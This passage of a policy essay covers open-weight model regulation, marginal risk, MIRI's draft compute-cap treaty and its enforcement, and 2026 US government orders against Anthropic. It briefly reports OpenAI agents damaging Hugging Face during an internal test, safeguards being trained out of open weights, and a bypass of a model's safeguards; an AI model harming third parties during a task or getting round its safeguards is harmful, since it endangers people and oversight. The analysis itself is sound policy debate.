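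Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI, objects to regulating the technology at all when the harm comes from its applications. After the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024) that the bill would have raised costs without making AI safer. Howard takes the same view and recommends, in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), legislating for systems rather than models. A hospital that installs an AI system would then have duties, but the people who trained the underlying model would not. Howard also argued in 2023 that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The attack on Hugging Face weakens that argument, since OpenAI's agents did the damage during an internal test. The incident doesn't count against open weights in particular, and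 Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

### The safety advocates' case against release

Safety advocates start from the fact that releasing a model's weights can't be undone. AISI points out that a developer that publishes the weights can no longer monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. The safeguards built into the model don't make up for this, because people with access to the weights can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

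Supporters of open weights accept much of this. In July 2026 a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But the signatories argue that defenders need capable models too, since attackers already use advanced AI.

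The two sides disagree mainly about whether defenders or attackers gain more from open models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The safety researcher Henry Papadatos called this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The answer probably differs by field, since a software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but vaccinating a population takes much longer.

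Permanence also gives advocates an argument for waiting, because developers cannot recall weights that turn out to be dangerous, whereas a legislature can repeal an unnecessary restriction. Howard replies that regulation may be just as hard to undo, because the companies it favours would become too powerful to challenge. That is plausible for a licensing regime lasting decades, but much less plausible for a six-month delay before publication.

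Some advocates would replace open release with structured access, in which outside researchers and auditors work closely with a model under agreed conditions but never receive a copy. This could preserve much of the research, but it would do less for competition because the developer could still set the price and refuse access to rivals.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes using marginal risk to decide which of these fears deserve a law. Marginal risk is the expected harm that publishing a model's weights would add, compared with what people can already do using closed models or older technology. It can be negative if release helps defenders more than attackers.

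The test has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes:

1. Specify the threat, including who would do what to whom.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of the additional risk from publishing weights.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that additional risk.
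6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Criminals were sending phishing messages that imitate banks before language models existed, and spam filters and bank security checks stop many of these messages however well they are written. An open model that writes better ones may add little harm, because writing them was never the hard part. Kapoor and colleagues found that past studies of misuse often covered only some of the steps needed to assess the risk, and that the research was insufficient to establish how much risk open models add.

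In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being. It advised officials to collect and evaluate evidence about open models instead, and to be ready to act, possibly with restrictions, if the risk grew.

The test can miss a large rise in total risk when developers release one model after another. Suppose a regulator blocks any release that adds more than five units of risk, and ten successive models add two units each. Each model passes because earlier models count as part of the baseline, but total risk has risen by 20 units. A regulator can avoid this by also comparing the risk after each release with the risk at a fixed date.

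Since 2024, open models have become much better at tasks that worry security officials. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly \$1,000 for each of six releases. This is much stronger evidence for the fourth step than anyone had in 2024, but it doesn't show how many criminals would do this, or how many of them couldn't have used a closed model.

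### How far open models lag behind closed ones

If open models match closed ones a few months later, defenders with access to the best closed models have those months to prepare. AISI calls this period preparation time. The shorter the lag, the less a law restricting only closed models would achieve, since users could wait for an unrestricted equivalent.

Epoch AI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not statistically significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model must have the higher estimated score. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

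Epoch gives two reasons the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. And the leading closed companies don't always release their best models, so the comparison leaves out some of the most advanced ones.

| Measurement | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, general capability, January to May 2026 | best available each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
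| AISI, 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch, cyber capability, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's overall figure of four to seven months is down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Its long test has 32 steps across a simulated company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the result of this test as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such networks. The networks also lack the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may slightly underestimate them. The results cover only cyber skills, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

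When the frontier is moving fast, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen, and AISI doesn't claim that open models will match them after the usual lag. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model on cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the American leaders by a wide margin, as The Decoder reported, and its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. The gap between open and closed models gives defenders some time, but probably not enough to replace a hospital's old software.

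### The EU's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known attempt to regulate general-purpose models without suppressing open ones. Developers of general-purpose models must normally give technical documentation to regulators on request and information to businesses that build on their models. They are exempt from both duties if they publish a model's weights, with information about its architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

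The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP of compute, and the European Commission can also designate a smaller model. Developers of these models, whether open or closed, must test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. An open developer can do the testing, but it will hear about only some of the incidents, and protecting weights from theft makes little sense once anyone can download them.

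Many of the leading open models have so far stayed below the threshold. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took $9.7 \times 10^{24}$, about 3% below the threshold. The DeepSeek estimate is too close to the threshold to establish which side the model is on, and a slightly larger successor would lose the exemption.

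Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer doesn't qualify for the exemption if it charges for its model or if the licence restricts who may use it. Epoch classes Meta's Llama 4 models as open weights with restricted use, so they probably fall outside the exemption even though anyone can download them.

### Law or business choice

Meta was the most prominent American company publishing model weights, but it kept its flagship model, Muse Spark, closed in April 2026. Epoch's data lists Meta's Llama 4 Scout, released a year earlier, as an open-weight model, and Muse Spark as available only through Meta's own service. No American law required Meta to withhold the weights. California's disclosure law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets developers publish them.

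The companies' market positions explain more. Meta gave away Llama 4 Scout, a model that few people would have paid for. It scored 130.6 on Epoch's index, 12 points below a model that OpenAI had released four months earlier. That comparison exaggerates how far behind Meta was, because Scout was the smaller of two models it released together. Muse Spark, which Meta held back, was competitive, scoring 155.1, within three points of the leader. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business. A year later he said that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, citing safety.

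Alibaba made a similar choice in China, publishing many of its Qwen models but offering Qwen3-Max only as a service. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that nobody else has, while chip makers profit from every model anyone runs.

The biggest moves away from open models so far seem to have been made for business reasons, but law has had some effect. In 2024 Meta withheld its image-reading Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, by which it mainly meant privacy law. Fear of future liability may also have influenced decisions that companies never publicly explained.

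### Proposals to restrict open weights in 2026

The most direct American proposals have targeted Chinese models. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, the Trump administration considered procurement limits and security warnings to discourage companies from using Chinese AI, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had earlier considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have meant Americans needed a licence to access their technology. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a *New York Times* report that the White House preferred to ban particular models. By mid-October, the administration had put no Chinese open-model company on the list over these concerns, as Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

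The July letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and others responded to this threat. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it later. The *Times* also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, whose low prices hurt the two companies. If that is right, it supports the skeptics' suspicion that closed developers would use security rules against open competitors, and it shows that signing a public letter is weak evidence of what a company lobbies for in private.

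Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers in December to preserve access to open weights, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

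China has proposed the most detailed restriction. On 16 October its commerce ministry published draft export controls on advanced AI models, with thresholds that include $10^{26}$ FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters and a global top-ten ranking on certain leaderboards. Shivam (2026) adds in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreigners could still use the models through websites and other online services. A Chinese company might therefore keep selling access to its best model abroad but need a licence to publish the weights.

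ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies had to start registering planned exports immediately, although it is not yet clear what counts as exporting a model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used only about a tenth of the draft's compute threshold, but if meeting any one criterion is enough, a model below the threshold could still be covered because of a high ranking. The strongest open models now come mainly from China, so a strict version of these controls could deprive the rest of the world of more open models than any American safety law passed so far.

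## Control of computing: how enforcing a cap could lead to authoritarian power

An export control applies when something crosses a border. A worldwide cap on training compute would go much further, because governments would have to find out who owns large numbers of AI chips, at home as well as abroad, and what the chips are used for. Skeptics fear that a state able to do this could control much else, and that it would never give up that power.

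The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has written down what enforcement would take. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley that has worked on AI risk for many years and turned towards policy in 2023, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains. A draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium had already appeared in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). In November 2025 four members of MIRI's governance team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a much stricter one than any law in force, led by the United States and China. Its main limits are these:

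- Nobody may train a new model with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must keep it in a monitored facility.

The ban starts at a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and training DeepSeek-V4-Pro probably took nearly ten times the permitted amount. People could keep using existing models. The coalition could lower the limits if training methods improved.

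Sixteen H100s cost about \$500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The chip limit also supports the training limit. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about $1.58 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second, so reaching the ban would take them

$$\frac{10^{24}}{1.58 \times 10^{16}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

or two years.

The case for going this far comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI system's goals emerge from training, and nobody can yet read them in the model's parameters or choose them reliably. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence built this way to have goals incompatible with human survival, and to be so capable that people would get no second chance to build it safely. One such system anywhere would be enough to cause extinction,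 so a halt in one country would achieve little. Their book suggests an even lower chip limit, equal to eight of the most powerful chips of 2024. Scher and colleagues think a halt, possibly lasting decades, would be justified even if the chance of extinction were only 10%.

### The enforcement chain

An executive council would govern the treaty, with the US and China as its first members. A technical body under it would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. The council could amend the treaty for everyone, but countries outside the council could only make suggestions.

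Enforcement would start in the factories, with inspectors following every new AI chip from fabrication to the data centre that uses it. A plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also limit how many AI chips are made worldwide each year. These powers would give the US and China a say over companies in third countries, above all TSMC in Taiwan, which makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips.

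To find the millions of chips already in use, national authorities would collect several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies, question data-centre technicians, pose as buyers to catch smugglers, and investigate unusual electricity use. Scher and colleagues also suggest sending inspectors to aluminium smelters to check that nobody has secretly turned one into a data centre. These measures would give police and trade officials new powers over companies and universities, though the draft does not call for a register of individual chips.

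Owners of any cluster above the 16-chip limit would have 120 days to get it into a declared facility, although the draft's timetable allows up to two years for finding the smallest of these clusters. They would still own the chips, but a university with 32 chips might have to send them to someone else's building and use them remotely. Every 90 days, each country would report the location and serial numbers of its chips to the technical body, which would also have to approve any move in advance.

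Inspectors would have the most direct power over developers. A developer planning a training run in the monitored range would have to show them its code and data and use only approved training techniques. It would also need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Either could refuse, so a Chinese inspector could stop a training run in Ohio. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

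Searches of suspected secret sites, by contrast, need the agreement of every council member. The US and China could therefore each block a search of their own territory, while a country outside the council could not.

Inspectors would remain in the data centres until chips could report reliably on their own use, which Scher and colleagues expect to take another two to five years of development. The draft would also allow the council to remotely switch off chips whose use it couldn't verify. A country whose banks and hospitals ran on AI would then have a strong reason to stay on good terms with both council members in any dispute.

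Countries that refused to comply would face sanctions and visa bans, and then "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips and military strikes. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters, and it could still be attacked if it then pursued superintelligence.

The draft also restricts research, since developers could otherwise get around a cap by finding methods that need less compute. Governments would ban some work on training methods and chip design, including publishing or teaching it. They would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so this affects few people, but it gives the state power over what they may research. That should trouble people worried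 about civil liberties more than data centre inspections do.

### How the powers could become permanent

In 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate on pausing AI. According to *Pause For Thought*, everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause would help. One participant, the researcher Matthew Barnett, pointed out in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that some moratoriums end quickly, like the one biologists adopted on recombinant DNA in 1974, while governments turn others into indefinite bans. He saw a considerable chance that an AI pause would become indefinite, and thought this would probably do more harm than good. *AI pause will likely backfire*, from the same debate, argues that a world authority strong enough to enforce a pause would make permanent global tyranny unacceptably likely.

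In a 2008 essay, *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan offered a reason the tyranny might be permanent. The totalitarian governments of the twentieth century either lost wars to outsiders or softened after the dictator died, when new leaders could see how much better people lived in freer countries. A world government would have no outsiders, and new technology might help it pick loyal successors. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if only one country is left.

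These are guesses, but they suggest that the main danger is losing independent countries, and MIRI's draft doesn't abolish any. The council has no army or police of its own. Its two members distrust each other, and each would keep its own intelligence services watching the other. For this to produce a permanent global tyranny, the two governments would have to merge or collude, and also use the inspection system for much more than AI.

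A cap that stays in force after it is no longer needed is much more likely. The treaty has no end date, and both the US and China must agree to relax it, so either could keep the ban in force even if the other wanted to lift it. Scher and colleagues see this as a strength, because it protects the limits from short-term pressure. They suggest conditions for ending the ban, such as a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, but somebody would still have to judge whether researchers had met them.

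Some safety advocates replied to Barnett that people and states would rather give up a pause than accept totalitarianism. That is probably true of most democracies, but Hitler, Stalin and Mao's governments acted without their citizens' approval. A register of all the large computers in a country would be useful to a dictator who later came to power, even if nobody had accepted dictatorship for the sake of a pause.

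*AI doomers will doom us*, a blog post by Haldar, describes how the powers to enforce a cap might spread. Inspectors who check data centres will want chips that report on their users. Because ordinary processors can also train AI, the inspectors will move on to those and will have to end encryption. Then they will need to monitor chip factories and electricity use to find hidden computers. Finally, the new authority will look for other technologies to protect humanity from.

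MIRI's draft does include chip reporting, factory monitoring and checks on electricity, but it leaves home computers and encryption alone. Scher and colleagues concede that home computers will eventually become dangerous too if training methods keep improving. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one of their main reasons for restricting research. Haldar's sequence therefore stops where they want it to only if governments can hold back the spread of ideas, which is harder than counting chips.

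Some American legislators want to limit the first step in this sequence, government restrictions on computing. In April 2025 Montana became the first state to pass a "right to compute" law. It requires government restrictions on the private ownership or lawful use of computing to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio proposed similar measures, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, a network of conservative state legislators, drafted a model bill.

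A right-to-compute law would be a weak defence against a treaty like MIRI's. Preventing extinction is a compelling interest, so a court would have to decide whether a limit of 16 chips is necessary and narrow enough. Federal law also overrides state law, so Montana couldn't exempt its residents from a cap that Congress enacted. A right-to-compute law is more useful against state and local rules. It can also include safety duties, as Montana's does by requiring a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls.

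### The Verdon and Leahy debate

Verdon and Leahy argued about bans and central power for almost three hours in February 2024. Verdon's company, Extropic, designs chips for AI, and the Reason interview *Guillaume Verdon* describes his aim as artificial general intelligence that no single corporation or government controls. The interview's title includes the question of whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", by analogy with the American right to bear arms.

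Leahy asked early on whether society should ever ban a technology, giving the example of a device that could destroy the universe. Verdon resisted the question for some time, but then conceded that some technologies might need to be banned. Late in the debate he also agreed that society should work on policy and improve its institutions, but he thought it was far too early to act on AI. When Leahy asked how anyone would know when the time was right, Verdon offered no test.

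Leahy also conceded that he couldn't say when AI would cause a disaster or which system would cause it. He compared AI development to rolling dice repeatedly without ever removing the fatal faces. That is a good argument for acting before there is proof, but it doesn't show how large the risk is, which a government would have to weigh against the powers it was taking.

Leahy argued that competition needs limits, and that people can settle their differences in words because the state has a monopoly on violence. Verdon had already accepted some of this in effect, since a ban on even one technology requires an enforcer. But a tyrant also has a monopoly on violence. Leahy gave a reason to have an enforcer, but Verdon was worried about who it would be and what else it might do.

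### Is enforcement by airstrike a call for violence?

After the debate, Verdon claimed online that Leahy had called for violence. Yudkowsky has faced the same accusation since March 2023, when he wrote in *TIME* that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike". He said explicitly that this included data centres in countries outside the agreement, and that people should fear a shooting conflict between nations less than a violation of the moratorium.

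The dispute resumed in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. The suspect had briefly been a member of an online group run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. A few days later, Shapira and John Alioto, an AI engineer, argued about the *TIME* passage in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* Both condemned the attack, and Alioto did not hold Yudkowsky responsible for it.

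Shapira argued that every serious law ends in force if someone refuses to obey it for long enough, so proposing a law is not a call for violence. Alioto replied that lawful violence is still violence, and that talking about it in a magazine is counterproductive because some readers will misunderstand. The dispute was by then mainly about how to define violent rhetoric. Shapira agreed that the passage met Alioto's definition, but he thought the definition far too broad, since it would also cover a proposal to let guards shoot someone trying to bomb a dam.

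Alioto had a better objection: Yudkowsky's policy would apply even to countries that had never signed the treaty. Suppose France stayed out and built a large data centre in Paris. Shapira partly conceded the point, saying that if only the US and China had agreed on a treaty and they then bombed France or Russia, one could fairly call that lawless and excessive.

His concession applies quite closely to MIRI's draft, which begins with a council of the US and China and permits strikes on non-members. A strike must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort except in an emergency, and nobody may use it to take territory or change a regime. But a single member may decide to attack on what it considers credible evidence, and the council reviews the decision only afterwards. The draft also treats anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization as trying to build superintelligence,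 so France could not defend an oversized training run by showing that it was for a translation system.

Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join once governments understand the danger, which would make such a case rare. They cite the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents. These show that governments already use force in this way, but not that it would be lawful here or that a nuclear-armed country would accept a strike without retaliating.

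### Could enforcement stay narrow?

Safety advocates reject the charge that a cap would lead to a police state. They argue that governments could enforce one without watching ordinary people, because frontier AI needs such unusual equipment. Nearly all the most advanced chips currently depend on TSMC's factories, ASML's machines and special memory from two or three companies, though China is building its own supply chain. Supervising a few factories would reduce the need to watch the public, but it would also give whoever supervises them control of an essential resource.

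Large data centres are also hard to hide. They use as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can see their buildings, waste heat and power lines. Scher and colleagues give estimates for clusters of different sizes:

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time needed to reach the $10^{24}$ FLOP ban | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy |
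| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |

Much of the intrusion in MIRI's plan comes from its low limit. A cluster of 1,000 chips could break the ban in less than two weeks, and a satellite might well miss it. The huge data centres that train frontier models are easy to see, but governments need the sales records, informers and undercover police to find the smaller clusters that the draft also covers. If the ban started at $10^{26}$ FLOP, the same 1,000 chips would need more than three years to break it, and inspectors could concentrate on a few hundred large sites.

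Nuclear inspection is the usual precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 facilities, with about 1,400 surveillance cameras, and has not become anything like a world government in over sixty years. This is real evidence that international inspection does not tend to grow into tyranny. But uranium has few everyday uses, whereas newspapers, hospitals and opposition parties can all use the same AI chips. Nuclear inspection has also failed several times. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. MIRI's treaty is supposed to prevent even one failure, so its inspectors would always have a reason to ask for more power.

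Engineers could also design verification to reveal very little. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does. If inspectors check that the connections are slow, they can rule out large-scale training without reading anyone's conversations. The draft also forbids inspectors to remove data from a training site, and allows less intrusive checks at sensitive facilities such as military ones.

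This works best for computers that only run existing models. Inspectors still have to see the code and data for a monitored training run. If existing models became good enough to do AI research themselves, inspectors would also have to know what people were using them for, which is much closer to the surveillance that skeptics predict. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that models had not obviously reached that point, though models have advanced a good deal since then. They also warned that the longer governments waited, the more invasive enforcement would have to be.

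Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the system they propose, but they consider the alternative worse. If a company builds a superintelligence it can control, perhaps ten people or fewer will hold more power than any government has ever had. In the earlier notation, tyranny is then already part of $p_0$, which the treaty lowers while adding a smaller $q$. This argument only persuades people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Scher and colleagues also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and controls exports of sensitive technology. It can put heavy pressure on an AI company without any treaty, as the 2026 US orders against Anthropic showed.

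MIRI's draft treaty could do more to keep the cap from becoming permanent. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that we should be able to restrain AI when safety requires it, and that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference. A treaty along those lines might lapse unless both the US and China renewed it every five years. Either government could then end the cap, whereas under MIRI's draft either can prolong it. MIRI would object that the cap might lapse before anyone knew how to build superintelligence safely. Whether someone wants the cap to continue or expire by default will depend on whether they fear extinction or tyranny more.

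## Government power over AI companies: the 2026 orders against Anthropic

The US government has no compute cap, but in 2026 it twice used older laws to put severe pressure on Anthropic. In March the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk because it wouldn't let the military use Claude for two purposes. In June the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew them for everyone. These orders are the best evidence so far for the fears that skeptics of regulation have about what officials would do with broad powers over AI.

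### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic says that in September 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Department wanted those two bans lifted too, and Amodei refused in February 2026.

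On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that buying from Anthropic posed a supply-chain risk to national security, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Supply-chain laws let the government refuse suppliers who might sabotage what they sell. The usual worry is a company like Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. The designation ended Anthropic's defence business and barred other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Department.

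Hegseth acted under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It challenged the designation made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, and the one made under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction that blocked the first designation, and a wider ban on Claude, until she could decide the case. On 8 April three appeals judges refused to suspend the second designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes their reasoning. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. MeriTalk explained that Anthropic could still work with other agencies, and that defence contractors could still use Claude outside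 their Pentagon work.

The final rulings also went against the government. In August Lin found the government's conduct "illegal and baseless", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. She concluded that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing them, and had no good reason to think the company would sabotage its model.

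On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority said the Department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations, and rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

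The judges disagreed over how to read the statute, which covers the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a developer that openly builds limits into its own model is manipulating it. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority could therefore accept Lin's conclusions and still rule for the Pentagon.

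Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Until the court acts, the government may be able to use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions it dislikes, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns contractors.

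The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, argues that a company may decline military business but can't become part of military systems and still keep a "private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic's defenders accept much of this argument, and most agree that the Pentagon could simply have ended the contract. They object to the further penalty, which restricts what other companies may use.

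Ball called the designation "attempted corporate murder", but Anthropic survived. The company says it has lost billions of dollars in business, yet on 19 November it listed on the Nasdaq after raising \$81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A startup dependent on defence contracts could hardly have paid for two lawsuits and waited eight months.

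### The export-control directive of 12 June

The second order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the letter came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

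American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if the foreigner is in California, which may be why the order covered people inside the country. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. A developer that doesn't know its users' nationalities cannot quickly remove only the foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told AI developers to consider whether they need nationality checks. With such checks, a similar order in future could leave American users unaffected.

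The letter cited national security but gave no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and thought it trivial, since the model had found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. The company doubted that any developer could make safeguards that were impossible to bypass. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release a new one.

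This is Anthropic's account, and the company had a strong incentive to play down the problem. Officials may have known more than they put in the letter, but if so, they gave the company no way to check or respond to that information before hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. The models were still unavailable four days later. The Fable line was available again by 1 September, when Anthropic released an upgraded version, Fable 5.1.

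The Defense Department had penalized Anthropic for refusing to remove restrictions. The Commerce Department then issued its order because, as far as the company could tell, someone had found a way around its restrictions.

### Patel's argument against handing over the tools

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* on 11 March, a week after the designation. He thought the Pentagon was entitled to refuse Anthropic's terms, and said that as defence secretary he would probably have refused them too, since a military can't let a supplier switch off something it depends on. But he was alarmed by the attempt to destroy the company for saying no.

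AI removes an old limit on surveillance, which is that nobody has enough staff to watch everything. Patel estimated what it would cost to have a model look at every camera in the United States. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds (about 3.15 million frames a year), 1,000 tokens per frame, and a price of 10 cents per million tokens:

$$10^{8} \times (3.15 \times 10^{6}) \times 10^{3} \times \frac{\$0.10}{10^{6}} \approx \$31.5 \text{ billion a year}.$$

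He expects the price of a given level of ability to fall tenfold each year, which would bring the annual cost to about \$300 million in two years. The estimate leaves out the cost of obtaining the footage, much of which is privately owned, and the price may not keep falling so fast. Even so, the federal government could easily afford the first year's cost.

Patel then turned to Anthropic's own politics. The company has urged Congress and the states to regulate AI, and has suggested that the most advanced systems may eventually need something like nuclear or financial regulation. Patel called this naive. Safety laws would rest on terms such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk" and "autonomy risk", which a government could interpret as it liked. He said that writing them into law would hand a power-hungry leader "a fully loaded bazooka", and gave three examples:

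- a model tells users that the administration's tariffs are a mistake, so officials call it manipulative and block it;
- a model refuses to help with mass surveillance, so it is a threat to national security;
- a developer trains a model to refuse unconstitutional orders, so it is an autonomy risk.

The third example should worry safety advocates most. They use "autonomy" to describe the danger that an AI system stops obeying anyone, but a government could apply the same word to a system that refuses an illegal order.

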